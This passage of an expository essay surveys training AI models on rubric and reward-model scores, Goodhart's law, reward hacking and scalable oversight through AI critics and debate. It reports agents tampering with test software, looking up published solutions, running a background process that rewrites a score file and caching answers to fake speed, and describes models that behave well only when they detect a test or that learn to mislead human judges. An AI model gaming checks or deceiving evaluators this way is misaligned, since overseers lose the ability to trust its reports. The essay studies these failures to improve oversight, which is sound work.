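Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a small language model on medical and scientific questions, most of which have no answer that a program could check. In the simplest version of their method, the reward for an answer is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of the j-th criterion, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is therefore the share of the available marks that the answer earns. With a single criterion that a program can check, this becomes the ordinary pass/fail reward of a verifier.

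One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first. The table applies their weights to two imaginary answers. The brief one mentions the formula and recommends 150. The dangerous one discusses the patient in more detail and recommends the full 780.

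| Criterion | Weight | Brief answer | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows each step before adjusting the dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Says how serious the acidity is | 0.3 | No | Yes |
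| Warns about correcting it too quickly | 0.9 | No | No |
| Reward | | 2.0/5.3 = 0.38 | 2.0/5.3 = 0.38 |

The two answers get the same reward, although one could harm the patient. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle, and they got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, kept the weights but set the reward to zero if an answer clearly failed any essential criterion. That rule would give the dangerous answer no reward and leave the brief answer's reward unchanged.

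They also used a program to check every criterion that had a definite answer, such as a time or a position in an image, and an AI judge for the rest. On tasks that combine images and text, this raised average scores across 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training that checked only the final answer. The gain is small but appeared with all three sets of training data.

Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways to train the same model on about 3,500 health questions. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 other questions from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations for which doctors wrote the marking criteria.

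| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge gives a mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| AI judge gives a mark out of ten after comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by an AI without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by an AI from reference answers | 35.9% |

Compared with using neither, a reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points to the judge's mark, and the two together added 12. So the rubric format and the expert knowledge in the reference answer both help. An AI given that knowledge could write rubrics about as useful as the human ones.

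In their main experiments, which used about 20,000 questions in each field, rubrics gave relative gains over the plain mark of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond result is more convincing because each answer is either right or wrong. On HealthBench, the AI model that gave the rewards in training also marked the test, though with the doctors' criteria, so some of the gain may come from learning what that model scores highly.

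### A model that judges its own stories

Gunjal and colleagues used a stronger model as the judge. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, did without one and had a model with 4 billion weights learn to write better stories from its own judgements:

1. The model writes eight stories for the same prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the model, as it was before this training, compares every pair of stories on one criterion, such as whether the plot has a clear structure.
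3. A story's reward on that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats.
4. After every 100 training steps, the researchers add a criterion. The newest one gets half of the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

Suppose there are three criteria, and a story beats six of the other seven on the newest one, three on one of the older ones and four on the other. Its reward is ½ × 6/7 + ¼ × 3/7 + ¼ × 4/7, or about 0.68. Comparing stories with each other keeps their rewards different however good the stories get. A judge that gives marks out of ten might give every decent story an 8, which would leave training no differences to learn from. New criteria are added because a model that trains on one criterion for too long starts writing worse stories overall.

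Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and 70.5 per cent of the time they preferred the trained model's story to the original model's. This is the strongest result in the paper, because the annotators had no part in the training. An AI judge on a fiction benchmark preferred the trained model's work 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for a model trained by the method of *Rubrics as Rewards*.

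Most of the improvement on fiction came from comparing stories in pairs, which reached 69.6 per cent even with all the criteria present from the start. Adding criteria one at a time but scoring each story separately reached only 55.7 per cent. Pairs made much less difference on HealthBench, where the full method raised the original model's score by 14.6 per cent and the same method without pairs raised it by 13.4 per cent. Motwani and colleagues explain that health criteria, such as whether a reply lists the side effects of a treatment, tend to have clear answers. A judge can settle these without a second reply to compare, but it's harder to say whether a single story has a good plot.

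Using the same 13 criteria for every health question worked slightly better than using rubrics written for each question, which gave 13.5 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues had found that general rubrics did worse than specific ones. The two findings may differ partly because Motwani and colleagues based the 13 criteria on HealthBench's own marking criteria.

### Where the score gets its intelligence

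Motwani and colleagues say their method needs no human annotations and no stronger model. That's true of the individual comparisons, but people wrote the criteria for stories, and the criteria for health drew on doctors' work. The frozen judge also learned what a clear plot is from human writing.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, used evolution to improve the guidelines that an AI judge follows. The judge reads the guidelines and two answers, lists the important differences between the answers, and writes a rubric for that pair. In each round, a language model proposed 32 edited versions of the guidelines by adding, deleting or changing criteria, and the program kept the best four for the next round.

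This search needed its own fitness function. Jia and colleagues scored the guidelines by how often a judge following them agreed with human choices on about 2,000 pairs of answers. The evolved guidelines raised accuracy from 85.4 to 90.7 per cent on one benchmark of how well judges pick the better answer.

They also compared an ordinary model of 8 billion weights, using the guidelines, with a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million preference pairs. The ordinary model averaged 82.6 per cent over four benchmarks and the reward model 77.6, but the ordinary model did worse on two of the four, and a much larger judge had helped to select the guidelines. Still, a few thousand human choices and a page of principles worked roughly as well as 26 million comparisons, because the judge could already interpret the principles.

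In each of these methods, the intelligence in the score comes from people, either directly through their choices or indirectly through models trained on their text. A defender of Deutsch could say that this was his point, since the judges already have the ability. But in 2012 he also concluded that anyone who automated the judging would have to know how to make an AGI. Christiano and colleagues fitted a network to 900 recorded choices without needing to know how people recognise a good backflip. People can pass on their judgement to a program without understanding how they judge, much as they can teach a child to speak without being able to state the rules of grammar.

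People can't be sure that a reward model trained on their judgments will score outputs very different from its training examples as they would. The model learns from outputs that people have seen, and a search for general intelligence would have to go well beyond them.

### New abilities and old ones

Training on such a score can give a system a new ability, as it did with the backflip. The robot started with random movements and no earlier training, and the evaluator's 900 choices contained at most about 900 bits of information. Everything else the robot needed to know, such as how hard to push off the ground, came from the simulator.

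A language model starts with far more. Before training their model on its own comparisons, Motwani and colleagues had it write several stories for a prompt and pick the best one. A much stronger model, GPT-5.2, preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. So the model could already write better stories than it usually did, and could often pick them out. The training made the better stories more typical, which looks much more like bringing out an ability than creating one.

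The medical results fit that description too. A few thousand questions with marking criteria are hardly enough to teach medicine, but they could teach a model which parts of its knowledge a doctor would want it to mention. Larger models also gained more from Motwani's method. After training, a model with 0.6 billion weights beat its earlier version 54.6 per cent of the time, and one with 14 billion did so 75.2 per cent of the time. The larger model presumably had more ability to bring out, but it was also a better judge, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

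A direct way to tell the difference is to sample the original model many times. If it gives a certain kind of answer once in 100 tries and the trained model gives it nearly every time, training has made an existing behavior more common. If the original model never gives that kind of answer in a million tries, it seems fair to call the behavior new.

In between, the distinction blurs. Suppose a task takes 40 steps, and the original model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a trillion attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95 per cent, it will succeed about one time in eight. The original model could already do each step, but for practical purposes it couldn't do the whole task. Training that brings out many small abilities can therefore produce a large one that nobody has seen before.

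Training needs a graded score, and human comparisons are good at providing one. When a robot falls in two early attempts at a backflip, a person can still see which attempt rotated further. Judges looking for general intelligence would similarly have to say which of two programs that lack it is closer to having it. If Deutsch is right that the ability is all or nothing, neither would be closer, and more comparisons and better reward models won't help. If he is wrong, people may be able to steer a search towards an ability they can't define, as long as they can tell which of two attempts is better.

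## What happens when an imperfect score is optimised

A score can rank ordinary outputs correctly and still fail once a search tries to maximise it. Yu and colleagues, who combined AI judges with automatic checks in their rubrics, explain that a judge's mistakes only add noise when it marks a fixed set of answers, but that training a model on those marks rewards any consistent mistake.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor guide to how useful its verdicts will be for training other models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares AI judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test, but training on their verdicts usually produced worse models. Some half-trained judges also produced better models than the finished judges did.

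This is a problem even for the weaker reading of Deutsch's premise 2. A score might rise with intelligence for every candidate seen so far, but stop doing so for candidates the search finds later.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in the form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

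*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one with a basketball team that picks players by height alone, and the same team can illustrate the others.

| Kind | What goes wrong | On the basketball team |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure reflects the goal only partly, so the top scorer owes some of the lead to other things | The tallest applicant usually isn't the best player |
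| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal only within the usual range | Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Raising the measure does nothing for the goal | The coach buys everyone shoes with thicker soles |
| Adversarial | Somebody who knows the measure manipulates it | Applicants stand on tiptoe under their long trousers |

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial kind is too broad to be useful, and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection has some merit, because a calculation shows that a measure with only the regressional fault is still worth following.

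### Picking the best of n essays

Suppose a program writes n essays and a marker picks the one with the highest mark. The essays' true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of them are between 45 and 55. The marker's errors also follow a bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, and are unrelated to quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case. An essay with mark s has an expected quality of

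50 + (s − 50) × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

where V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Here the fraction is 25/50, so half of the winner's lead over the average essay is noise.

| Essays | Winner's mark | Winner's true quality | Quality with a perfect marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.9 | 55.4 | 57.7 |
| 100 | 67.7 | 58.9 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 72.9 | 61.5 | 66.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 84.4 | 67.2 | 74.3 |

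With a worse marker, whose errors have a standard deviation of 10, four fifths of the lead would be noise. The top-marked of 100 essays would get a mark of 78.0 and have a true quality of 55.6. The winner's mark overstates its quality, but in every version of this example, searching through more essays still gives a better winner on average.

That changes if the marker occasionally makes a huge mistake. Suppose that one essay in 1,000, good or bad, mistakenly gets 100 extra points. With 10 essays this hardly ever happens, and the winner's quality still averages 55.4. With 100 essays it averages about 58.0. With 1,000 essays there is usually at least one such mistake, and when there is, an essay with 100 extra points always wins. The average falls to about 54.8, so the largest search does worse than the smallest.

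In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of optimising a score depends critically on the tail of its errors, meaning how often very large ones occur. They call Goodhart's law weak if too much optimisation is merely useless, and strong if it is harmful. A developer who tests a score on a few hundred typical outputs learns very little about that tail.

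### A stand-in for human judgement

Researchers had often seen models get worse when they trained too long on a reward model, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the effect systematically. Asking people to judge the results at every stage would have been too expensive. They used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people:

1. The gold model, which had 6 billion weights, compared 100,000 pairs of answers and picked the better answer in each.
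2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to predict those choices.
3. They optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models. They did this either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model, which had no part in step 3.

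With enough optimisation, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Two curves fitted the gold score well:

Best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d measures how far the optimisation has moved the language model's answers from its original ones. d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute this divergence, one takes an answer from the optimised model, divides its probability under that model by its probability under the original, takes the logarithm, and averages over many answers. For best of n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 10 answers gives d = 1.18, and picking the best of 1,000 gives d = 2.43.

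The constant α measures how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β measures how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gain of only 0.75. At d = 4, or 24 million answers, the gain is zero, so the chosen answer is no better than one picked at random.

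Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This makes it much more convincing than a curve fitted only to known results.

They link α to the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, which makes the true gain smaller than the predicted one. They attribute β and the eventual fall mainly to the extremal kind. For example, if longer answers were better in all the comparisons that a reward model learned from, the model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in those comparisons, and at some point the extra length stops helping.

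Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Training them on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than chance. Making the language model larger had surprisingly little effect. A model with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d.

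The main weakness of the experiment is the gold model. Gao and colleagues point out that people's choices can differ from what people really want, and their set-up can't measure this difference.

### What later work has revised

The 2022 curves don't say how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the true gain:

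gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true quality, K is the KL divergence (d squared), M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit assumes that the true qualities are independent and follow a bell curve.

The gain depends on M in this way because M comparisons can include at most 2M different answers, and they give no information about any others. The most anyone can do is therefore pick the best of those 2M, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, as with the essays. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), doubling the gain possible with 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

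To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The peak gain followed √(ln M) closely. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the gain grows very slowly. The experiments selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, and didn't train a new model on the scores.

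The formula also gives a rule for when to stop. K should grow in line with ln(pM). Stopping earlier wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and going further risks optimising the reward model's mistakes.

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline reported in 2022 also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the training data is complete. Retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends using several reward models at once.

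Larger reward models still seem to be the most dependable remedy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training on a 7-billion-weight reward model raised scores largely by making answers longer, while training on a 72-billion-weight one kept the length much more stable. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that enlarging the reward model kept helping even after it was bigger than the model it was training. The finding that the size of the trained model hardly matters is less certain, since *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that it rests on only two sizes.

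### A theorem about safe proxies

Reward hacking means scoring well on an objective without doing what the objective was meant to reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) collects examples. In a racing game, a boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. An evolutionary search for an oscillating circuit found one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. A robot meant to grasp an object put itself between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to have grasped it.

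Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe from this. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected score on the proxy and lower the expected true reward. They proved that, under broad conditions, a proxy that can't be hacked must be one of two things. Either it gives every policy the same score, or it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. The theorem assumes the following:

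- The environment has a finite number of states and actions.
- Each reward depends only on the current state and action.
- The true reward does not give every policy the same value.
- The system can choose its actions at random, and the set of allowed policies includes every slight adjustment of the probabilities around at least one policy.

Their example of a cleaning robot shows why random choices matter. A homeowner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, there are eight possible policies, and switching to one that earns more reward never leaves fewer rooms clean.

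If the robot can choose at random, it might clean the kitchen every day and the attic on a random half of days. It then earns an average of 0.5 points and cleans an average of 1.5 rooms a day. If it instead cleans only the attic every day, it earns 1 point and cleans 1 room. Switching to the attic alone raises the reward but leaves the owner with fewer clean rooms, so the proxy is hackable.

The theorem does not rule out optimising a proxy safely. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never move from one to the other. A robot that started by cleaning nothing and learned to earn the maximum reward would end up cleaning at least two rooms, which is a big improvement. The theorem also doesn't measure the size of the loss, which could be tiny.

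Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if its only flaw is giving a low score to some excellent policy. A dishwashing robot's reward would count as hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, although nobody expects a robot to do that while learning to wash dishes. They also proved that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, there is a useful proxy that can't be hacked, though finding it is a separate problem.

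Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, suggest a more practical definition of reward hacking. The proxy need only correlate with the true reward in the situations that an ordinary "base" policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This happened in their simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control, and in training on human feedback.

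Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that a penalty for moving away from the base policy can guarantee some improvement in the true reward. The penalty can be smaller when the score correlates more strongly with the true reward. Gao and colleagues had found that the usual KL divergence penalty worked no better than stopping early. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalised changes in which situations the system ends up in, using a different measure of distance, and got better results.

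The guarantee gets weaker as a search moves further from an existing system. It is therefore useful for making a chatbot slightly better, but less useful in a search for general intelligence, which would have to go a long way from any system that already exists.

### Gaming a rubric

Developers have moved from reward models to rubrics partly because a list of criteria seems harder to game than a single number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and an AI judge checked every criterion.

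The judge was a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of a panel of three leading models on 83 per cent of the medical criteria and 76 per cent of the scientific ones. The strong judge agreed with the majority on 92 per cent in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

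| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, roughly two thirds of the new credit in medicine was undeserved. This figure is probably too low, because a criterion counted as rejected only if all three models rejected it. The weak judge had seemed fairly accurate before training, when it marked answers that had not been optimised to get high scores from it.

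The damage also appeared on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by doctors. With the weak judge, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36 per cent of the mistakes, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, such as naming one of two required drugs. In 35 per cent it credited something the answer had only implied, and in 29 per cent it accepted something merely related to what the criterion asked for. These proportions hardly changed during training, so the model probably produced more of the kinds of answer the judges already misgraded, rather than finding new ways to fool them.

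A better judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the earlier model on 78.4 per cent when it did not.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics help to explain this, because about 90 per cent of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only about 9 per cent was for avoiding errors and other faults. It's much easier to list what a good answer should mention than to list every way an answer could be wrong or padded.

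This evidence is limited because each combination of judge and field had only one training run, the AI models on the panel may share blind spots, and nobody retrained the model with more balanced rubrics to see whether that would help. Still, the panel reached opposite verdicts on the same answers with and without the rubric, so the judges' competence can't be the whole explanation, and the rubric itself was a poor description of a good answer.

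Mahmoud and colleagues also found an easily computed sign that training has gone on too long. They had the model write answers given the rubric, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. It was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The weak judge's own scores kept rising, so they gave no reason to stop.

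### Three requirements for a verifier

Programs that run tests make fewer mistakes of this kind than AI judges, but a model can game them as well. The Qwen Team, which builds AI models at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes this in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). It sets three requirements for anything that verifies a coding agent's work:

- Scalability: it must be cheap enough to run on the huge number of attempts in training.
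- Faithfulness: it must reflect what the user wants, and not some narrow substitute.
- Robustness: it must stay faithful on unusual work, and under pressure from a model that is getting better at scoring well.

The Qwen Team thinks most methods meet only two of these. Software tests are quick to run and fairly robust, but cover only a small part of what users want. AI judges are also quick to run and cover more, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but far too slow.

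Even without any hacking, a test can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) cites a review of SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks. The reviewers flagged 38.3 per cent of the tasks they examined for vague instructions, and 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject a correct solution.

The Qwen Team trained a model to repair real software, with a reward for passing the project's tests. The model could cheat in several ways. Attempts that looked up the published solution passed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for all attempts and 41 per cent for those that tampered with the testing software. Only about 4 per cent of attempts looked up the solution, but a reward for passing would tend to make such attempts more common.

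So the team added a monitor that checks the commands, files and websites in each attempt and penalises suspicious steps. An AI reviewer regularly searches recent attempts for new tricks and adds them to the monitor's list. The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with signs of cheating | 28.57% | 0.56% |
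| Passed, with no signs of cheating | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Judged only by the share of tests passed, the model trained without the monitor was better, although the model trained with it solved 50% more problems without cheating. However, the same monitor was used to penalise cheating in training and to count it at the end. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may partly have learned to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. An independent check, like Scale AI's panel, would have helped to show which happened. The rise in honest solutions is harder to explain away, but it was also measured using the monitor.

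The team had a similar problem with web pages. AI judges that looked at the code and at screenshots rewarded longer and longer code. When the judge instead scored what happened as a program clicked through the page, code length stayed stable and the pages scored better in tests. The new judge was harder to fool because adding code doesn't by itself make a broken button work.

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so verifiers have to improve along with them. It calls reward hacking inevitable, citing Skalse and colleagues, but their theorem shows only that hacking is possible. The conclusion is also too strong as a general law. The kernels that check proofs in Lean apply fixed rules that don't need to change when provers improve, and faults in their code can be fixed without changing what counts as a proof. The conclusion is much more convincing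 where the verifier checks a proxy for something nobody has stated exactly, as is the case for most software and almost certainly for general intelligence.

Zeng and colleagues show how much work it takes to improve a verifier. Before releasing their programming benchmark, they attacked early versions of its verifiers. One attack left a program running in the background that rewrote the file containing the score. Another attack, on a task to make an encryption function faster, stored old answers and returned them whenever an input was repeated. It appeared to run 194 times as fast as the original function, while the legitimate reference solution ran 38 times as fast. They could block both attacks only because somebody had already thought of them.

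### Models that know about the test

In 2022, Gao and colleagues didn't expect to see the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could do this. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how it was scored.

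Even a model that doesn't attack a test may behave differently than in ordinary use if it suspects it is being tested, which makes a good result harder to interpret. The model might behave well everywhere, or only when it thinks it is being checked. More tests of the same kind won't show which is true, because the model may recognise those too.

Selection can make this worse. Suppose developers test many versions of a model for cheating and keep those that pass. Some never cheat, while others cheat only when they don't detect signs of a test. Both get the same perfect score, so the search doesn't favour the honest ones.

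## Judging work beyond the judge's own ability

A proof checker can verify proofs it could never find, but only because someone has defined exactly what counts as a proof. For most other work, the judge is a person or an AI model, and as AI systems improve, they produce more work that the judge could not. Deutsch's claim that judges "need to have the target ability themselves" then matters in practice, because developers will want to select for abilities that no available judge has.

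Sometimes the judge can't follow the work. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The project involves many small decisions about data and statistics, most with several plausible options. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics about different groups of people and write up only the most surprising one, and the finished paper could still look sound.

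In other cases, the judge can understand the work but has to wait years for the result. Anyone can read a new plan for teaching six-year-olds, but it takes about 15 years to see what kind of adults they become. A search that needed 20 rounds of selection on that result would take 300 years.

People can also disagree about what is good, as they do about research taste, strategy and philosophy. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a paper that four reviewers for ICLR, a leading AI conference, scored 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. When four people rated the paper from a single AI-written critique instead, they gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. They agreed more, but perhaps only because they had all read the same critique.

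### Wrong answers that people believe

A judge who can't tell whether work is correct may reward whatever sounds right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one, a model read a question about a long story, picked one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes and a copy of the story to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, which they could check by running their own tests.

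For each task, the evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions, from before and after it was trained on a stand-in for human approval. Training raised their approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with another. On the programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write less readable programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

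*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes serious faults that Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in this experiment when they set out to build on it. The training code cut the stories so short that about 87 per cent of the questions had no answer in the remaining text. The reward model never received the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding convincing. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer language model, training raised the model's accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. However, they repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study.

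In the 2024 experiment, the reward model was not given the story, so its score couldn't reflect whether an answer was right. Persuasiveness was almost the only thing it could reward, and the resulting answers misled real people. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary preference training makes models misleading, but it is better evidence of what happens when a model is trained on such a score. A judge who can't follow the work is in much the same position as that reward model.

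### AI critics

One remedy is to give the judge an assistant that looks for flaws:

1. A model does a piece of work, such as writing a program.
2. A critic, which may be a copy of the same model, lists specific faults. It might report that the program crashes when a list is empty.
3. A person checks each reported fault, in this case by running the program on an empty list.
4. The person scores the work in the light of the faults that turned out to be real.

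The person then only has to confirm the flaws instead of finding them. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues found that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that Saunders and colleagues also found larger models to be better critics but to produce work that was harder to criticise. It isn't obvious which effect will be stronger as models grow.

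In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critique to a human one 63 per cent of the time, and the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. The models also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

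By 2026, AI critics could find real faults in published science. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One scientist called an AI's criticism "a good point that was missed by the human reviewers". *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that, across the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 per cent on a measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, compared with 48.2 per cent for the top-rated human review.

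However, GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were correct less often than the human ones, and the AI reviews overlapped far more with one another than the human reviews did. Five AI critics may therefore be much less than five times as useful as one. An earlier test, from 2025, used 91 errors that authors had confirmed in their published papers. No model found more than 21.1 per cent of them, and at most 6.1 per cent of the errors a model reported were among those 91. At that rate, a reader has to check about 16 reported errors to find one of the confirmed ones. Newer models probably do better, but checking false alarms takes up the time that the critic was meant to save the judge.

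### Debate

A critic can be wrong or misleading, so it makes sense to let the other side reply. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models on the following game:

1. Two models see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge, who may know much less than either model, decides which one said the most useful true things.
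4. One model's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues support it with a result from complexity theory. A fast judge who can only check a written solution can handle the problems in NP, such as the logic puzzle with 100 unknowns. If an opponent can reply, the judge can also settle whether a player has a move that works against every response. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

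Counting primes shows how a debate can help a judge check a claim beyond the judge's own ability. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks how many are in each half. The true counts are 15 and 10, so Alice has to lie about one of them, perhaps by saying 11 for the upper half. Bob picks that half, and Alice has to split it again. After about seven splits she is defending a claim about one number, such as that 91 is prime, and the judge can check that 91 is 7 × 13. For all the primes up to 2^1000, the debate would take only 1,000 splits.

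The result assumes optimal play, meaning that both debaters always find the best thing to say, however much computing that takes. Bob has to know which half contains the lie. He can count the primes up to 100 himself, but no known method could count the primes up to 2^1000.

Irving and colleagues' experiment avoided this problem by using a very simple game. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge program that saw nothing else of the picture. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

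#### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

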